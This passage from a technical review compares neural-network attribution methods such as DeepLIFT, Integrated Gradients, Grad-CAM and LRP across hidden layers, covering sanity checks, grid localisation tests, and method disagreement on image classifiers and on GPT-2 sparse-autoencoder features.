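Smoother maps were not clearly more faithful. For DeepLIFT at the hidden layers of the ImageNet models, the surrogate's insertion score was 2.1% higher than the original network's, but its deletion score was 11.8% higher, which is worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network relies on fewer pixels because its strided convolutions give some more influence than others, while the surrogate uses pixels more evenly. That can't be the whole explanation, because the backward hook leaves the network unchanged and still raised the deletion score by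 16.2%. Some of the checkerboard pattern probably reflects which positions matter most, even though it makes the map hard to read.

### Which layer did best

Herdt and colleagues compared DeepLIFT, IG and the plain gradient at the input and at many hidden layers, and Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. They tested three ImageNet models on 500 images and a tumour-detecting ResNet18 on 500 patches of lymph node tissue from the Camelyon16 dataset. The table gives each method's best result for the two standard ImageNet models, with the layer in brackets. Layers are written as stage and block, so 2_3 is a block in the second stage.

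| Model and score | DeepLIFT | IG | Gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34, insertion (higher is better) | 0.679 (2_3, surrogate) | 0.663 (2_3, surrogate) | 0.559 (4_0, forward hook) | 0.648 |
| ResNet34, deletion (lower is better) | 0.045 (1_2) | 0.052 (1_2) | 0.081 (1_2) | 0.127 |
| ResNet50, insertion | 0.706 (3_1, surrogate) | 0.683 (4_2, surrogate) | 0.531 (3_4, backward hook) | 0.684 |
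| ResNet50, deletion | 0.044 (1_2) | 0.052 (1_2) | 0.071 (1_1) | 0.147 |

A hidden layer gave the best result in six of the eight comparisons (four models, two scores each), and DeepLIFT was the best method in six. The exception to the advantage of hidden layers was a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial changes to its input. For that model, IG at the input had the best insertion score, 0.544, against 0.397 for Grad-CAM, and IG's lowest deletion score also came from the input. This is probably because such training already makes input gradients smoother, which leaves less for a hidden layer to improve.

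The best layer also depends on the score. In the table, the first stage always does best on deletion, and a deeper one always does best on insertion. This fits the finding in *Making Sense of Dependence* that finer maps do better on deletion and coarser ones on insertion, so part of the apparent effect of depth may be due to resolution.

There is also a selection effect. For each method except Grad-CAM, which had only one setting, Herdt and colleagues reported the best of many combinations of layer and repair, while the input offers only one layer. With that many attempts, some hidden layer could come out slightly ahead by chance. The differences on deletion are too large for this to explain, but it might explain the difference between 0.706 and 0.684 on insertion.

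Herdt and colleagues also checked that the scores depend on what the network has learned, using the weight-randomisation test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Researchers still debate how to interpret this test. Herdt and colleagues computed DeepLIFT maps at ResNet34's first stage and replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer and working back. Insertion and deletion scores generally got worse as they randomised more layers. But even with every layer randomised, the maps did slightly better on deletion than random noise, so the architecture alone accounts for a small part of the score.

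Another weakness of the deletion results is that the test favours DeepLIFT and IG. Herdt and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with zero after normalisation, which is grey for the ImageNet models, and used the same value as the baseline for their attributions. DeepLIFT and IG therefore estimate how much each part contributes relative to the same grey that replaces deleted pixels, while the plain gradient and Grad-CAM use no baseline image. This may partly explain why Grad-CAM's deletion score on ResNet50 is more than three times DeepLIFT's, while on insertion, which starts from a blurred image, Grad-CAM is level with IG. Grad-CAM's coarse map also hurts it on deletion, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. Repeating the deletion test with a different replacement colour would help separate them.

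## Comparing methods at the same layer

Researchers often compare a Grad-CAM map from the last convolutional layer with an IG map from the input. The Grad-CAM map usually looks cleaner, but the difference may come from the depth rather than the method, because Grad-CAM covers only the classification head while IG covers the whole network.

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) separated the two by applying every method at the same layers of the image classifiers VGG11 and ResNet18. In their 2023 study, which describes cutting a model in two, Rao and colleagues extended the comparison to seven convolutional networks and added LRP.

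### Four images in one grid

Rao and colleagues joined ImageNet photographs into 2 × 2 grids, using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. They computed 2,000 attributions per method for each test. In the basic test, the grid pointing game, the four photographs show different classes and the target is the logit of one of them. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution at pixel $p$, the localisation score for sub-image $x_i$ is

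$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

The score counts only positive attribution. A map with all of it in the correct sub-image scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25, which is chance level.

A low score doesn't prove that a method is wrong, because the network's input is the whole grid. In one grid with two breeds of dog, features of one dog affected the logit for the other breed. A map that highlights both dogs may then accurately describe the model.

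A stricter test, DiFull, removes this ambiguity. Each sub-image goes through the convolutional layers separately to its own classification head, which has no connection to the other three sub-images, so any attribution outside the target's sub-image is an error. Rao and colleagues also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it.

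DiFull can show that a method is wrong, but it doesn't test whether attribution falls in the right places within the correct sub-image. A method that scattered attribution at random there would still score 1, so Rao and colleagues treat a high DiFull score as necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

### Results at three depths

| Method | Grid game, input | Grid game, last convolutional layer | DiFull |
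|---|---|---|---|
| IG and gradient × activation | Close to chance | Good | Near-perfect at every layer |
| Grad-CAM | Median below chance | Good | Also highlights the disconnected image of the same class |
| LRP, positive contributions only | Good | Good | Near-perfect at every layer |
| Occlusion | Weaker than at deeper layers | Good | Near-perfect, slightly lower at deeper layers |
| RISE | Poor | Poor | Poor |

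IG and gradient × activation improve steadily with depth and match Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM performs poorly except near the end of the network, so most of its apparent advantage comes from the layer where people normally use it.

For ResNets, the match at the last layer follows largely from algebra. Only average pooling and one linear layer come after it, so the gradient of a class logit is the same at every position of a channel, and averaging it, as Grad-CAM does, changes nothing. Gradient × activation summed over channels therefore equals the Grad-CAM map before its final ReLU, and IG with a zero baseline gives the same values. The ReLU doesn't affect the localisation score, which ignores negative values. VGG19 has several nonlinear layers in its head, so the agreement there is an empirical finding.

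The methods' scores differ again on DiFull. The gradient is exactly zero in the disconnected sub-images, so IG and gradient × activation assign them zero attribution. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all positions before multiplying it by the activation, so it can assign attribution to disconnected sub-images. Suppose each of the four sub-images has one position, and a channel has activation 3 in the top-left and bottom-right sub-images. The gradient is 1 in the top-left and 0 elsewhere. The channel's weight is then 1/4, so Grad-CAM gives 0.75 to both sub-images and scores 0.5. Gradient × activation gives them 3 and 0, and scores 1. LayerCAM also avoids this error because it keeps a separate gradient for each position.

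In an ordinary ResNet this error can't occur at the last layer, because every position has the same gradient. It matters at earlier layers, and in networks whose head treats some parts of the image differently from others.

RISE fails for a different reason. A random mask that reveals the target sub-image usually reveals pixels elsewhere too, so RISE attributes part of the output to those pixels. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 masks, and a partial check with 6,000 gave similar results.

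### Blurring the input map

The noise in input-level maps is fairly easy to remove. Rao and colleagues blurred the IG map with a Gaussian kernel and compared the result with Grad-CAM at the last layer. The table gives the rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores for different kernel widths.

| Kernel width (pixels) | VGG19 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|
| No blurring | 0.30 | 0.16 |
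| 9 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 17 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 33 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 65 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 129 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 257 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

The correlation of 0.78 is between the methods' scores, not their maps, so blurred IG tends to do well on the same grids as Grad-CAM. On VGG19, IG with the widest kernel localised better than Grad-CAM, even though IG explained the whole network.

Blurring works because neighbouring errors cancel. In these networks, the gradient × input values sum to the logit, apart from the biases. If a network combines information mostly over short distances, summing them over a small region therefore approximates that region's contribution.

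The explanation fails for networks with batch normalisation, a layer type that recentres activations around zero. This makes the sign of an individual contribution close to arbitrary and moves much of the information into the biases. Blurring gradient × input did little for ResNet152, where the correlation with Grad-CAM never exceeded 0.18. Rao and colleagues then tried a VGG19 with batch normalisation, and blurring stopped helping gradient × input there too. Blurring improved IG on both kinds of network.

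SmoothGrad, with 15 noisy copies of each image, localised less well than blurring in three of the four cases tested, and it takes much more compute. But the grid game favours blurred maps, since the score depends only on which quarter of a 448 × 448 image the attribution is in. Blurring would lose the detail needed to tell which part of a dog mattered.

### Why LRP scored so well

LRP had the best localisation overall, and it did well even at the input. This depended heavily on one setting. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions as relevance moves backward:

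$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i (w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+)}{\sum_h a_h (w_{hk} + \gamma w_{hk}^+)} R_k, \qquad w^+ = \max(w, 0)$$

A unit with relevance 1 might receive contributions of +3 and −2 from two lower units. With γ = 0, those units get relevance 3 and −2. With γ = 0.25, a common choice, they get about 2.14 and −1.14. As γ grows without limit, their relevance values approach 1 and 0, so the negative contribution disappears.

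Rao and colleagues tried γ = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25 in the convolutional layers, and also the limit where only positive contributions count. Values up to 0.01 localised poorly, especially at the input, while higher values localised well at every depth.

They attribute this to negative contributions, which flip the sign of the relevance passing through them. After many layers, positive attribution at the input no longer corresponds to positive attribution at the last layer. Without negative contributions the sign never changes, so the input map keeps the last layer's good localisation. The high score therefore partly reflects how well the last layer localises, and the map leaves out everything that inhibited a unit along the way. Choosing γ by localisation score alone would be a mistake.

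Ignoring negative contributions can also give two networks with identical outputs completely different maps. Rao and colleagues inserted an extra linear layer into the DiFull network. Most of its units copy the original signal, but one new unit adds up all the activations from the disconnected images, and another holds the negative of that sum. The next layer adds the two, so they cancel.

For example, if the original signal is 2 and the disconnected activations sum to 100, the next layer receives 2 + 100 − 100 = 2, as before. But the positive-only rule divides relevance between the 2 and the 100, so about 98% goes to images that can't affect the output. With γ = 0, the relevance of the two new units would cancel in the backward pass. LRP's near-perfect DiFull score therefore depends on the network being written in the usual way, not just on the function it computes.

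### Randomising the weights

A map can localise well without depending on anything the network has learned. The weight-randomisation test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* can detect this. Researchers can randomise the layers cumulatively, working back from the last one (cascading randomisation), as Herdt and colleagues did, or randomise a single layer at a time. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what was in the randomised weights. A companion test in the same paper retrains the network on shuffled labels.

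In an Inception v3 image classifier, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed under cascading randomisation, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. Guided backpropagation is a gradient variant that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

The results for IG and gradient × input depend on the similarity measure. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had random weights, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, so the outline remains visible even when the gradient is meaningless.

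*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani et al., 2021) also found that IG's rank correlation dropped close to zero once the last layer was random, and that results depend on how the new weights are drawn. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) instead changed the task, training networks on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed on this task. A failure can therefore come from the choice of images as well as from the method.

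In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. They compared it with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images, replacing the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did better than the gradient, gradient × input and IG on the occlusion test, but worse on the randomisation test.

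Part of the reason is that noise passes the randomisation test. A popular similarity measure, SSIM, includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have zero covariance, so their similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result.

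An accurate map should also keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, whatever the upper weights are. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more of this structure. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolution in a ResNet34, the new logits remained strongly correlated with the old ones.

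Large activations also tend to dominate when the weights are random. Binder and colleagues prove that if two equal-sized groups of activations feed one unit, and every activation in one group is at least ten times any in the other, the smaller activations have at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive total from the larger ones.

Several of these researchers helped invent LRP, which scores poorly when the test is used to rank methods, but the argument about noise holds regardless. They recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check for whether the weights have any effect. They also suggest measuring change only at inputs that the lower layers respond to, and leaving out the attribution that passes through skip connections. Both changes are hard to define for networks in general. Researchers still use the original procedure; for example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025)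 applies cascading randomisation to a new image classifier and reports absolute correlations.

### Which side of the source layer is random

At a hidden source layer, the randomization test is useful when only the weights above the layer are randomized, because this changes the function being explained but leaves the activations unchanged. A map that stays the same doesn't depend on those weights, though a method that multiplies by the activations can be expected to keep part of its old pattern.

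If only the layers below change, the function being explained stays the same but receives different activations. A heatmap of raw activations, which ignores the target, would change and so pass the test. The plain gradient at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet would correctly stay the same, because the network above that layer is linear and hasn't changed.

Cascading randomisation mixes randomising layers above the source layer with randomising layers below it. When Grad-CAM is applied just below a one-layer head, the first step randomises the whole function it explains, and later steps only change the activations that function receives. For IG at the input, every step changes the function being explained. Comparing the two methods' curves therefore confounds method with depth. A fairer test would use the same source layer for both methods and randomise only the layers above it.

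### Networks that learned different things

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, changed what the network learned by changing its training data, which avoids the odd behaviour of random weights. They trained classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of each in another, and on none of the images in a third.

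The first group of networks clearly used the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. But the input maps barely reflected this. For all three training sets, the watermarked area got about twice the average attribution when a watermark was present and about the average when it wasn't. Across five attribution methods, the presence of the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation, and whether it had been informative or merely common in training explained 2–3%.

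This is strong evidence against treating a highlighted watermark as proof that a network learned a shortcut, but weaker evidence that the maps are wrong about the network. Clark and colleagues took absolute values, which discarded the sign, the most informative part of IG in the randomisation tests. A feature can also affect the output without having been a useful clue in training. The networks trained without watermarks also became less accurate when watermarks appeared, so some attribution to the watermarks is correct. The experiment covered only maps at the input and would be worth repeating at a hidden layer.

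### Networks built by hand

DiFull establishes which parts of the input should get zero attribution. Setting a network's weights by hand can also establish which pixels should get attribution. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *AttributionLab* why designing the data isn't enough. They trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter, but the network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge.

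Their main hand-built network finds the most common colour among patches on a plain background. For each target colour $(R, G, B)$, it computes

$$C(r, g, b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

where each $I$ is 1 if that colour value matches and 0 otherwise. $C$ is therefore 1 only when all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels, so every pixel in a patch matters equally and the background doesn't matter at all. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters.

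Zhang and colleagues scored each map by precision (how much of the attribution falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how much of the relevant area it covers). A method failed if its F1 score, which combines the two, was below 0.5.

- IG failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), as the baseline. Background pixels don't differ from that baseline, so they get exactly zero. Occlusion also passed only with the right replacement colour.
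- DeepSHAP, a method that combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.
- Grad-CAM passed for pixels that raised the target's score. Zhang and colleagues blurred the correct answer to allow for its coarse map, and didn't test it on negative contributions.

A single failure shows that a method isn't reliable for all networks of this kind, but a pass is evidence only about the network tested. That network, a colour counter, is far simpler than a trained classifier. The comparison also has the problem described at the start of this section, since Grad-CAM works from hidden activations and IG from pixels.

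Zhang and colleagues used the same network to check the insertion and deletion scores. They ranked the attribution methods by each score and compared each ranking with one based on how well the methods found the right pixels, which are known for this network. In a version of the network that reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the ranking by correct pixels, with a rank correlation of 0.02, and the correlation for deletion was 0.47. Without that behaviour, the correlations rose to 0.42 and 0.61.

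### Language models

Rao and colleagues left transformers, the architecture behind language models, to future work. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) applies six methods, including conductance, IG and gradient × activation, to the 22nd and last layer of the language model ModernBERT. Using the same layer makes the comparison fair, but the last layer leaves the least computation to explain. In Rao and colleagues' image classifiers, different methods also agreed most at the last layer.

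*Matryoshka attribution* compares methods across all depths at once, on 12 combinations of task and model, using four language models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. In the simplest version, each method ranks the same components: every attention head, every MLP block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) and the input. The test keeps the top-ranked components and replaces the activations of the rest with those from a contrasting prompt. The score depends on how much of the model's original preference for the right answer remains as the number of kept components varies.

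The paper's own method, which learns a ranking by gradient descent, beat every other method, partly because it was trained to maximise the same difference in logits that the test measures. The score also heavily weights large sets of components, and even a random ranking gets about 0.25. On a second measure, which favours small sets that still give the right answer, IG came close to the learned ranking and sometimes beat it.

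The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads mostly as the learned ranking did, but ranked MLP blocks differently. Direct replacement of single components, AttnLRP (a version of LRP for transformers) and a version of IG that samples random points on the path were much closer to the learned ranking on both component types. A comparison limited to attention heads would have missed most of the disagreement.

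## What agreement between two methods shows

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods could easily have disagreed. At the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, the formulas for IG, gradient × activation and Grad-CAM reduce to one, so their near-identical maps are not three independent confirmations.

### Methods that have to agree

Suppose the target is linear in the source layer, so $F(u) = \sum_i w_i u_i + b$. The gradient is $w_i$ everywhere, and gradient × (activation − baseline) gives $w_i (u_i - u'_i)$. IG averages a gradient that never changes, so it gives the same number. For Shapley values, switching $u_i$ from its baseline to its actual value changes the target by the same amount whatever else is present:

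$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = w_i (u_i - u'_i) \quad \text{for every set } S$$

Averaging over all orders therefore does not change the attributions. With weights (2, −1), activations (3, 4) and baseline (1, 1), all three methods give attributions of 4 and −3. Their sum is 1, which equals the increase in the target from its baseline value.

If a method averages over many baselines, the result is $w_i(u_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the mean of the baseline values. The identity holds only for the version of Shapley values that replaces absent features with baseline values. Another version replaces them with values predicted from the features that are present. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. If $F = u_1$ and $u_2$ always equals $u_1$, the predictive version gives half the credit to $u_2$, even though the model ignores it.

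Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used the identity to check their code. On a linear classifier, IG, gradient × (activation − baseline) and SHAP (a family of Shapley estimates) differed by less than one millionth. Such a check catches a wrong baseline or a dropped sign in one method, but not a mistake that all three share, such as reading the wrong token. It also gives no information about the model, because the methods would agree on a classifier with random weights too.

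### Concept importance at the last layer

The same algebra covers learned concepts. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, broke a layer's activations into concepts and applied attribution methods to the amount of each concept. Let $u_i$ be the amount of concept $i$ in an image, $v_i$ its direction in the last layer, and $w$ the class's weights. Feeding the rebuilt activations to the classifier gives the logit

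$$y = b + \sum_i u_i s_i, \qquad s_i = v_i \cdot w$$

Each attribution method then has a closed form.

| Method | Score of concept $i$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | $s_i$ |
| Gradient × activation, IG from zero, occlusion | $u_i s_i$ |
| RISE | $b + \frac{1}{2}\big(u_i s_i + \sum_j u_j s_j\big)$ |
| VarGrad, the variance of the gradient over noisy copies | 0 |

(Fel and colleagues print an extra factor of ½ for IG, but completeness rules it out. It doesn't affect any ranking.)

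Suppose an image of an espresso contains 4 units of "foam" with $s = 1$ and 1 unit of "cup handle" with $s = 3$. The gradient scores them 1 and 3, and gradient × activation scores them 4 and 3. With $b = 0$, RISE gives 5.5 and 5, the same order as gradient × activation. The gradient correctly shows that one more unit of handle would add more to the logit than one more unit of foam, but the foam already present contributes more than the handle.

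Fel and colleagues also adapted three faithfulness scores to concepts. C-Deletion and C-Insertion are the usual deletion and insertion scores with concepts in place of pixels, and a missing concept is set to zero. C-μFidelity draws many random sets $S$ of $m$ concepts and computes the correlation between summed attributions and measured drops:

$$\text{corr}_{S,\ |S| = m}\Big( \sum_{i \in S} \varphi_i, \;\; F(u) - F(u_{\setminus S}) \Big)$$

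They prove that gradient × activation, IG, occlusion and RISE all get the best possible value on all three scores at the last layer, because removing a set of concepts there lowers the logit by exactly the sum of their $u_i s_i$. For example, deleting foam first lowers the logit from 7 to 3, while deleting the handle first lowers it only to 4. C-μFidelity is exactly 1 even for RISE, because every set has the same size, so RISE's constant adds the same amount to each sum.

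Meaningless concepts would get these perfect scores too. Fel and colleagues also tested eight methods at four depths of a ResNet50, found the best scores near the end, and took this as a reason to explain the last layer. Scores probably improve with depth partly because less of the network remains to be explained, and what remains is closer to linear. That makes the output easier to divide among concepts, but better scores don't show that late concepts reveal more about how the network works.

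### Measuring agreement

When two methods can give different results, there are several ways to measure how much they disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about what they count as disagreement. Twenty-four said they don't compare raw attribution values across methods, because the scales differ. Instead, they look at which features rank highest, in what order and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues used these answers to define six measures.

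The table shows each measure's value for two attributions of the same four features, (5, −3, 2, 1) and (4, −2, −3, 1). The first four measures use the top $k = 3$ features by magnitude.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ that appears in both lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
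| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the ranks | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 5/6 |

The rank correlation here uses magnitudes. If the signs are kept, it falls to 0.4.

Each measure has its own chance level. Two random lists of $k$ features out of $n$ have an expected feature agreement of $k/n$. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features on several datasets, including COMPAS, which has seven features describing criminal defendants. Chance feature agreement on COMPAS is therefore 0.71, and no two lists can score below 0.6. They report that feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be slightly higher than the other measures on this dataset, as one would expect from their chance levels.

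In a large hidden layer, both methods may give most SAE features a score of zero. A rank correlation over the whole dictionary then mainly measures whether the methods agree on which features score zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore computed correlations only over features with nonzero scores.

### What to match first

Two attributions are comparable only if they explain the same quantity. At a hidden layer, five settings matter most.

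| Setting | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Target | A unit that raises every logit equally contributes to a class's logit but not to its probability. |
| Source layer | An input map covers the early layers, while a hidden-layer map leaves them out. |
| Token position | One score covers only the last token, while another adds up all tokens. |
| Baseline | A unit with the same activation on every input can get credit with a zero baseline, but gets none if the baseline is its average. |
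| Sign | A strongly inhibiting unit comes first when ranked by magnitude and last when ranked by signed value. |

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices of this kind, which also include the path from the baseline and the distribution of perturbations. But not every choice should be matched. Layer IG and conductance differ only in their path, so using the same path for both would remove the difference being compared.

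If the source is a set of extracted concepts, both attribution methods need to use the same set. Otherwise, a difference in their importance scores could come from the concepts rather than the methods. Fel and colleagues measured how much concept directions changed when they were extracted from different subsets of images, with lower scores meaning more stable concepts. For ResNet50, k-means clustering scored 0.08 and non-negative matrix factorisation 0.14. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, scored 0.38.

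### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods at the input on tabular, text and image data. On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with IG, but each method disagreed strongly with both methods in the other pair. The closed forms for a linear layer give the same two pairs, with the first scoring sensitivity and the second scoring contribution.

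On a news classifier with words as features, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, agreement depended heavily on whether the methods scored whole regions or individual pixels. KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near the input, scored regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90. IG and SmoothGrad scored pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

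Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that much of the disagreement between methods arises because they measure different things, not because some are worse. They trained a network on simulated data where one variable, $X_2$, has a mean of 2 and adds its own value to the outcome. When $X_2 = 2$, the correct values for an ideal network are 1 for the gradient, 2 for gradient × input, and 0 for IG from the average baseline.

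They also repeated the COMPAS comparison and found the same low agreement on how features rank within each case. But for methods other than plain gradients, the attributions of a single feature correlated highly across cases. In a linear model, changing the baseline shifts all of a feature's attributions by the same amount, so the correlation across cases stays at 1, but the order of features within a case can change completely.

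The choice of baseline doesn't fully explain how much methods agree. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME, IG, DeepLIFT and two SHAP methods on five language tasks, using the padding token as the baseline wherever a method needed one. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, and left out pairs of closely related methods. The average τ was 0.43 on a single-layer recurrent network and 0.11 on DistilBERT, a small transformer. On one set of film reviews, τ between IG and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for the recurrent network and 0.05 for DistilBERT.

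The same two methods can give nearly interchangeable results on one model and almost unrelated results on another. The transformer is further from linear, so the methods can differ more on it. A fault in applying DeepLIFT to transformer layers could also produce a low correlation, and the correlation alone isn't enough to distinguish the two causes.

### Agreement without matching effects

Most of these comparisons look only at attributions to the input and don't check whether the methods that agree are right. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared methods at a hidden layer and also checked whether they were right. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,768 features at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small and recorded the features at the last token of each film review. They then trained a linear probe and a small neural-network probe with 32 hidden units to predict from these features whether a review was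 positive. The probes' accuracies on validation reviews were 76% and 74%, respectively.

In their main comparison, Xie and Al-Moubayed used 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of reviews. They used every method to explain the probe's output before it became a probability, with 100 training reviews as the baseline. They then averaged each feature's signed attributions over 2,000 other reviews to get its global score.

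The methods had to agree on the linear probe. On the nonlinear probe, the rank correlations of their attribution magnitudes were 0.80 between IG and gradient × (activation − baseline), 0.62 between IG and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient × (activation − baseline). The size of the probe's weights was nearly uncorrelated with all three (0.04 at most).

Xie and Al-Moubayed intervened on GPT-2 itself by adding a small amount to one feature at the last token and decoding the result back into the layer. They then measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The table gives rank correlations between global scores and these changes. An asterisk marks results that remain significant after correction for the number of tests.

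| Probe and score | Size of the change | Direction of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: SHAP, IG, gradient × (activation − baseline) | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear: probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Nonlinear: SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Nonlinear: IG | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Nonlinear: gradient × (activation − baseline) | 0.197 | −0.031 |

When the researchers changed the feature at every token instead, the correlations with size fell slightly, and none of those for the nonlinear probe remained significant after the correction. This is an example of the token mismatch, since the attributions cover only the last token.

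The paper reports that four of eight tests on the linear probe survive. Three of those four are SHAP, IG and gradient × (activation − baseline), which are identical on that probe, so one result is counted three times. Treating agreement between methods as evidence also counts the same result more than once, but the mistake is harder to see.

### Why the directions came out near zero

Much of the failure on direction follows from how the global score works. For the linear probe, it equals

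$$\Phi_j = w_j (\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average over the 2,000 reviews and $\mu_j$ its average over the 100 baseline reviews. Both are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference is sampling error and its sign is a matter of chance. If the true average is 0.50, one baseline sample might average 0.47 and another 0.53, and the feature's global score would change sign. Correlations near zero are then to be expected, even if GPT-2 used the features exactly as the probe does. The probe's weights have stable signs, and they did predict direction.

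SHAP has the same weakness on the nonlinear probe. Swapping a review with a baseline review reverses the sign of every Shapley value, so the values average to about zero. The shared baseline may also inflate the agreement between methods, since all three scores contain the sampling error of the same 100 reviews. Repeating the comparison with a different baseline sample would show how much of the 0.42–0.80 agreement remains.

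Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared global scores with local ones, which are SHAP values for a single review. For each of 100 reviews, they ablated the features that ranked in the top 20 on either score. The table gives the average rank correlations between the scores and the effects of ablation.

| Probe | Features | Size: local | Size: global | Direction: local | Direction: global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
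| Linear | All candidates | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.135 | −0.158 |
| Linear | Active only | 0.202 | 0.285 | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Nonlinear | All candidates | 0.345 | −0.223 | 0.102 | −0.239 |
| Nonlinear | Active only | 0.077 | 0.371 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

Among active features, global scores predicted the size of an ablation's effect clearly better than local scores on the nonlinear probe, while the difference on the linear probe could be chance. Local scores seem far better when inactive features are included, because they largely reflect which features are on, and ablating a feature that is already off does nothing.

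Local SHAP keeps its advantage on direction among active features, and Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. That is true of the average they used, but its signs are close to arbitrary, which makes it a weak comparison for local SHAP. The very small p-values don't resolve this problem, because all 100 reviews use global scores from the same baseline sample. Averaging only over reviews where the feature is active would be a fairer comparison.

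### Inserted and deleted sentiment

Xie and Al-Moubayed edited 100 pairs of sentences to get cases with a known cause. For deletions, they removed the only sentiment word from a sentence. For insertions, they added "it was" plus a sentiment word to a neutral sentence. They then tested whether attributions could separate the features that changed from randomly chosen ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

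| Score | AUROC, insertion | AUROC, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Local SHAP | 0.792 | 0.520 |
| Global SHAP, IG, gradient × (activation − baseline) | 0.792 | 0.509 |
| Probe weights | 0.610 | 0.503 |

GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction for 70% of insertions and 77% of deletions. A less sensitive measurement therefore does not explain the failure on deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, and that attribution detects a feature's presence better than its absence.

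The two edits also differ in position, since an inserted word always comes just before the final full stop, where the researchers read the features, while a deleted word can be anywhere in the sentence. The inserted clauses are nearly identical, so the same features are likely to change each time. This would explain why a single global ranking did as well as one made for each sentence. Inserting words in the middle of sentences would separate the effect of position from the effect of the type of edit.

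### Explaining a probe and changing the model

The design's biggest limit is that the attributions explain a probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this deliberately, to test explanations against the language model rather than the function the methods already had access to. But a low correlation then has at least two possible causes. The method may misdescribe the probe, or the probe may rely on features that GPT-2 doesn't use in the same way.

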